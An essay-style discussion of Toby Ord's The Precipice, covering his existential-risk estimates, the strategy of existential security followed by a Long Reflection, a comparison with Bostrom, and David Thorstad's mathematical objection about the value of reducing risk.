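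Parfit's comparison persuades only people who think the loss of future generations matters in itself, or who value something else that would end with humanity. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books admired much of Ord's book but found his case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. That objection concerns how much weight the future deserves, and someone who gives it little can still accept that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom and that the danger to people alive today is serious.

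### What Ord counts as wisdom

On a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined wisdom as the ability to make wise decisions about humanity's future. He treated humanity as a group agent, as people treat a country when they ask whether a trade policy is in America's interest. A group agent can be patient or impatient, prudent or reckless, and Ord called such traits civilisational virtues and vices. In the book, he wrote that humanity lacks maturity, coordination and foresight.

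He illustrated the lack of maturity by comparing humanity to a person who risks their whole future for the sake of the next few hours. A typical species lasts about a million years. If humanity does the same, it has lived a fifth of its life, like a 16-year-old who will live to 80. By Ord's rough reckoning, a four-year election cycle is then about four hours of this person's life (nearer three, given a lifespan of 80 years), and politicians who think three elections ahead are planning for half a day.

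Coordination fails because countries compete. Ord thought a unified humanity would not find its situation very hard, since it could develop powerful technologies carefully and invest in good institutions. But with competing countries, if one holds back, others may develop the technologies anyway and create the same danger.

Foresight is weak too. Ord told Fitch that societies push their most talented people to develop technologies but put little emphasis on managing those technologies. He also observed that most of the people governments affect are not yet born and have no vote.

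Ord's most vivid case comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The crew had no radio contact and could not tell whether war had begun. The ventilator had broken, carbon dioxide was building up and men were fainting from the heat. The captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, consented. On the flotilla's three other submarines, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to launch. But B-59 also happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was required too, and he refused.

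The Americans also showed poor foresight, because they had a policy of full retaliation but had not expected the Soviet Union to use a small nuclear weapon at sea. The case is strong evidence that humanity was not wise enough in 1962, but one would have to compare decisions over time to learn how fast wisdom grows.

Some of Ord's examples suggest that wisdom can grow quickly. Few people thought of environmental damage as a moral question before the 1960s, and many now consider avoiding it central to being a good person. The world's nuclear stockpiles also shrank for decades after 1986. But institutions can lose abilities. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord said that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control had fallen short of his high opinion of them during the Covid pandemic. One hypothesis he mentioned was that both had lost skills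 they rarely needed. Countries united against the virus at first, but within months they divided along familiar national and political lines. On this evidence, "falteringly" describes the growth of wisdom better than "not at all".

### The estimate of one in six

Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. Michael Aird discussed them soon after the book appeared, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

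| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals differ from people's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
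| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the risks are independent, these figures combine to about 18 per cent, close to one in six. AI accounts for more than half of the total. Nuclear war and climate change, the two best-known dangers, together account for about a hundredth of it, although they also make other catastrophes more likely. Ord told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if nobody had to fear a war between great powers. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the direct risk he assigned to nuclear war. His estimates therefore imply that coordination between states has a large role in reducing risk.

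Ord did not calculate most of his estimates from past frequencies, because none exist for such events. Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risks can be, but for the others he had to judge from the best available evidence. For AI, he started from the observation that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because of human mental abilities, and might lose control of their own future to something cleverer. He cited a 2016 survey in which more than 300 machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. He also noted that researchers trying to align AI with human goals were among the most worried. This evidence supports taking the danger seriously, but it does not establish his estimate of one in ten over one in five or one in fifty.

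Ord said each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If they were all wrong in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from about one in 18 to one in two. Aird suspected even this range was too narrow, and he was unsure what the AI estimate covers. Ord mostly described a system that seizes control, but Aird listed other possibilities, including an obedient system in the hands of a malicious owner. If the estimate leaves those out, the total should be higher. Ord published numbers despite such problems because he wanted critics to have something definite to correct. "I'd love to be pinned down", he wrote in a passage that Pablo Stafforini's website reproduces from *The precipice* (2020).

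In his 2024 talk Ord repeated his main estimates and gave no new ones, since most were rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. He did say which way each risk had gone:

- Climate risk was down. The world was no longer on the path of highest emissions, and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
- Nuclear risk was up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.
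- Pandemic risk was mixed. Vaccine developers had become much faster, but scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous in laboratories, and AI might help more people to do so.
- AI risk was also mixed. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from text and were not inherently agents pursuing goals, and governments had begun to act. But the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

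Ord separated two causes of the changes in climate risk. Cutting emissions made the world safer, and the better estimate of warming showed that it had been somewhat safer than people thought all along. Research that improves such estimates does not directly reduce the danger, but it helps people focus their effort where the danger is greatest.

### Safety first, then reflection

Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity. The first phase is to reach existential security, which he described as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". In the second, the Long Reflection, people work out what future they want, and in the third they bring it about. The forum post *what is existential security* reproduces his reasoning.

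In the first phase, people have to preserve humanity's potential by dealing with immediate dangers, which Ord compared to fighting the latest fire. They also have to protect it by changing norms and institutions so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He wanted both efforts to proceed at once. People don't have to predict every future risk, as long as society reliably takes each new one seriously when it appears.

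In his 2024 talk, Ord gave two examples of technologies for the immediate task. The first, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. A doctor could use it to identify a mysterious illness, and a city could test its waste water for an unknown virus whose genetic traces were growing exponentially, possibly before anyone had symptoms. The second was cleaning indoor air with filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both work against new pathogens, natural or engineered, and both require little from the public. Ord also thought that research on them helps defenders without helping attackers, which makes them clear candidates for Bostrom's differential technological development.

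For the longer task, Ord looked to institutions that represent people not yet born and make countries cooperate. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who can question the government and demand answers. Ord suggested going further, perhaps with a chamber that reviews laws on behalf of future people, or an international "constitution for humanity" that guards against existential catastrophe and leaves other choices open. He asked how such a chamber could avoid capture by present political or corporate interests, but did not claim to know. He also warned that institutions designed never to fail might overreach and limit humanity's potential in another way.

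Ord did not recommend a general attempt to slow technology. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that only a few people were thinking seriously about the long-term future, and that they would waste their energy and probably annoy those they hoped to persuade if they argued against progress. He also objected in principle, because he thought humanity would probably achieve less than 1 per cent of what it could without better technology. He preferred to make humanity wiser, and wanted society to devote as much time and talent to governing new technologies as to developing them.

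This leaves room for restraint in particular cases. Ord was worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and Thorstad reports that he opposed research on deflecting asteroids because others could use the same methods to direct an asteroid at the Earth. In 2024 he feared that competition would make it harder for AI companies to "pull the emergency brake". His practical argument against slowing technology is that campaigning for a slowdown is a poor use of a few people's time, which would no longer hold if a large part of the public wanted a particular technology slowed.

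### How low the risk must stay

Existential security does not require zero risk. Ord imagined a budget of risk for humanity's whole future, which each generation should use sparingly. If the risk were 1 per cent in every century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90 per cent.

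The starting level of risk matters as much as its decline. If the risk starts at one in six and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is only about 17 per cent. If the risk halves each century, the chance is about 70 per cent. This is why Ord combined urgent work on present dangers with slower work on institutions.

Ord thought a continuing decline in risk might be easier to achieve than it sounds, because some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once. People who understand existential risk better can pass on what they know, and an institution can outlast its founders. Humanity might also reach a technological ceiling, which would be the point in the technological completion conjecture where people have every important capability. Nobody would then invent new ways to destroy humanity, but people would still have to manage the existing dangers.

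### The Long Reflection and its problems

Ord saw no need for humanity to rush once it was safe. He told Fitch that the Long Reflection could last for centuries and would be a public conversation open to anyone. People would discuss how to govern many planets, how far to alter their bodies and minds, and whether to seek one unified future or many different ones. He thought these questions would be easier to discuss before people scattered to other stars and lost contact.

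Ord estimates that humanity would lose little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but each year this removes only about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever use. Over 1,000 years of reflection, the loss would be one part in five million. If that reflection lowered the chance of a disastrous choice by even a thousandth of a percentage point, the gain would be 50 times the loss.

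Keeping everyone waiting would be hard, however. A single group could settle the question for everyone by sending self-replicating probes to other stars, and an authority strong enough to prevent this for centuries might become a permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. He could reply that a humanity that has reached existential security will already be good at coordinating. In that case, the first phase has to produce both low risk and a way to restrain impatient groups without oppressing them.

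Centuries of discussion may not lead to the truth. Ord acknowledged that ideas spread for many reasons besides being true, and hoped that a culture of rigorous debate would give truth more influence over which ideas spread. Philosophers already have such a culture and still disagree about ethics, so debate alone may not be enough. Even without agreement, the reflection could still be useful if it led people to keep many options open.

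Superintelligence complicates the timing of the reflection. If people build one that shares their aims before the reflection begins, it might do centuries of thinking in days, and humans would have little reason to spend centuries on the task themselves. If it acts on goals that people gave it in haste, the reflection comes too late. Ord's order of events works best if AI helps keep the world safe and leaves the largest choices to people. Dai's doubts about AI philosophy support that arrangement, since people who cannot check a machine's moral arguments would do well to think for themselves before accepting them.

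### Where Ord and Bostrom differ

| Question | Bostrom | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| What lags? | Defences behind weapons in 2002, and insight and coordination behind technology in 2013 | Humanity's maturity, coordination and foresight |
| What should people advance? | Protective technologies in 2002, with strategic analysis and capable groups of people first in 2014 | Protective technologies, and institutions that make humanity more patient and united |
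| What should come first? | Defences before weapons, and a solution to the control problem before superintelligence | Existential security before any choice about the final shape of the future |
| Who answers the hardest moral questions? | Perhaps a superintelligence that works out what people would want | People, over a long public discussion |

Bostrom and Ord both oppose a general halt to technology, and both would put off most of the deepest philosophical questions, as Bostrom advised in his discussion of philosophy with a deadline. They differ most over broad improvements to society, such as world peace, which Bostrom did not make a priority in 2014. Ord's estimate for great-power war makes peace look more valuable, but it does not show that a few more people working on peace could bring it about.

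Ord also emphasized moral attitudes more than Bostrom, who more often asked which discovery or invention should come before another. Ord wanted people to ask what humanity should do, taking into account all the generations that have lived and may live. A government can follow Bostrom's 2002 advice by moving money from one laboratory to another. To follow Ord's advice, the government itself would have to change, which would do more good if it worked but is much harder to plan.

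### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argued that in many cases, the higher existential risk is, the less valuable it is to reduce it, though the opposite seems natural. He accepted, for the sake of argument, both a high risk and the view that future people matter as much as present ones, so his objection does not depend on rejecting the ethics that Ord shares with Parfit.

He began with a simple model that he credits to Ord himself. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk, r, and every catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then

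v(1 − r) ÷ r.

The whole future is worth 5v if the risk is one in six, because humanity probably won't last long, and 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, Thorstad showed that its value is f × v. With a risk of one in six, a 10 per cent cut raises the chance of surviving the century by one in 60. Surviving is worth 6v, which is v for this century plus an expected 5v for later ones, so the cut is worth 0.1v, or a tenth of one century's value. If the risk were lower, the same proportional cut would be less likely to save humanity but would save a longer expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

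Thorstad then relaxed the assumptions. The table shows the results of his formulas for a 10 per cent cut in risk, both at Ord's level of risk and at a level a hundred times lower.

| Assumption | Risk of 1 in 6 a century | Risk of 1 in 600 a century |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| The tenth century is worth 10v, the hundredth 100v | 0.6v | 60v |
| The tenth century is worth 100v, the hundredth 10,000v | 6.6v | about 72,000v |
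| Constant value, but the action cuts the risk in every century | 0.67v | 67v |

In every row but the first, the action is worth far more when the risk is low. Someone who believes that risk is high and will stay high should expect a short future, which limits the value of protecting it. Thorstad concluded that pessimism about risk weakens the case that reducing it has astronomical value.

The way out, he thought, is to suppose that the high risk is temporary. Suppose it lasts for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

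f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s.

With a risk of one in six per century for three centuries and 0.1 per cent per century after that, a 10 per cent cut is worth 0.04v + 11.56v, or about 11.6v. The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and the second is the gain afterwards. The total is 116 times the cut's value in the simple model.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 3 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
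|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 11.6v | 3.3v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 116v | 32v | 0.1v |

The gain from reducing existential risk is large only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compared two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying. One will be safe after the weekend and should spend heavily on surviving it. The other will be safe after a year, but will almost certainly die before then whatever happens, and might as well enjoy the time. The astronomical value of reducing existential risk therefore depends on a lasting fall in that risk, and Thorstad doubted that anyone had given good reason to expect one.

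### Whether growing wisdom could lower the risk for good

Ord's natural answer to why existential risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replied that neither Sagan nor Ord had said much about why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would reduce risk by so much. In Ord's own terms, the risk has to fall from one in six to about one in a thousand, a 167-fold reduction, while technology grows more powerful.

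Thorstad tested two of Ord's civilisational virtues. The first was unity. A country that protects the world from catastrophe gains only its own share of the benefit. If a country has 5 per cent of the world's people, joining a single world state would therefore raise the importance it gives to existential risk no more than twentyfold. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. The second was patience. Governments can appoint commissioners for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

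The argument about patience is the stronger of the two. Counting population measures how much more a united world would be willing to pay for safety, but Ord mainly wanted unity because it would end the competition that makes restraint difficult. Two rivals may each want to stop an arms race and still be unable to. An enforceable agreement that let them stop could sharply reduce the risk, even if neither cared more about humanity than before. It is unclear whether such an agreement could last for thousands of years.

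Thorstad also rejected two other routes to safety. The first was economic growth, which Aschenbrenner argued would lead societies to spend more on protection as they got richer. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main threats come from new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their money optimally. The second was settling space. A colony on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Ord put natural risks at only one in 10,000, and a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would very likely take over Mars too.

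Ord's example of a steadily falling risk suggests a reply to Thorstad, whose model has a long dangerous period followed by a sudden drop. Suppose the risk starts at one in six and falls by a tenth each century. It takes about 49 centuries to reach 0.1 per cent, and in Thorstad's table a dangerous period that long makes early protection almost worthless. But with the gradual decline, humanity still has a 17 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the future could last a million centuries, each worth v, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth about 3,500v. Early protection can therefore be very valuable without a short period of danger, as long as the risk keeps falling. Thorstad could fairly ask why anyone should expect an unbroken decline over thousands of years. Ord's reasons (accumulated understanding, durable institutions and a limited stock of new dangers) make such a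 decline possible rather than likely.

The mere possibility of a lasting fall in risk may be enough to justify reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after three centuries, and otherwise it stays at one in six forever. The expected value of the 10 per cent cut in risk is then about 11.7v, nearly all of it from the case where the risk falls. Thorstad found the arguments for a lasting fall inconclusive, which is compatible with giving it a 10 per cent chance. However, this reply relies on an outcome that will probably not happen, and some people distrust decisions made that way.

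Reducing the risk can also be worthwhile even if its value isn't astronomical. In a world of 8 billion people, if every catastrophe killed everyone, cutting a one-in-six risk by a tenth would save about 133 million people on average. Thorstad accepted that some projects might be justified by their benefits to people alive today, and sympathised with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. But he disputed the claim that this work is vastly more important than, for example, reducing poverty. Thorstad (2024) later argued, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that correcting three common errors brings the value of such work well below the leading estimates.

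Thorstad left aside, as too complicated for his paper, the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. The omission matters because AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk estimate. If the danger from AI is a step risk, which humanity faces once, surviving it would remove that part for good. By Ord's figures, the remaining risk would still be about 9 per cent a century, far too high for a long future, so AI would also have to help people control engineered pandemics and any other threats they had learned to make by then.
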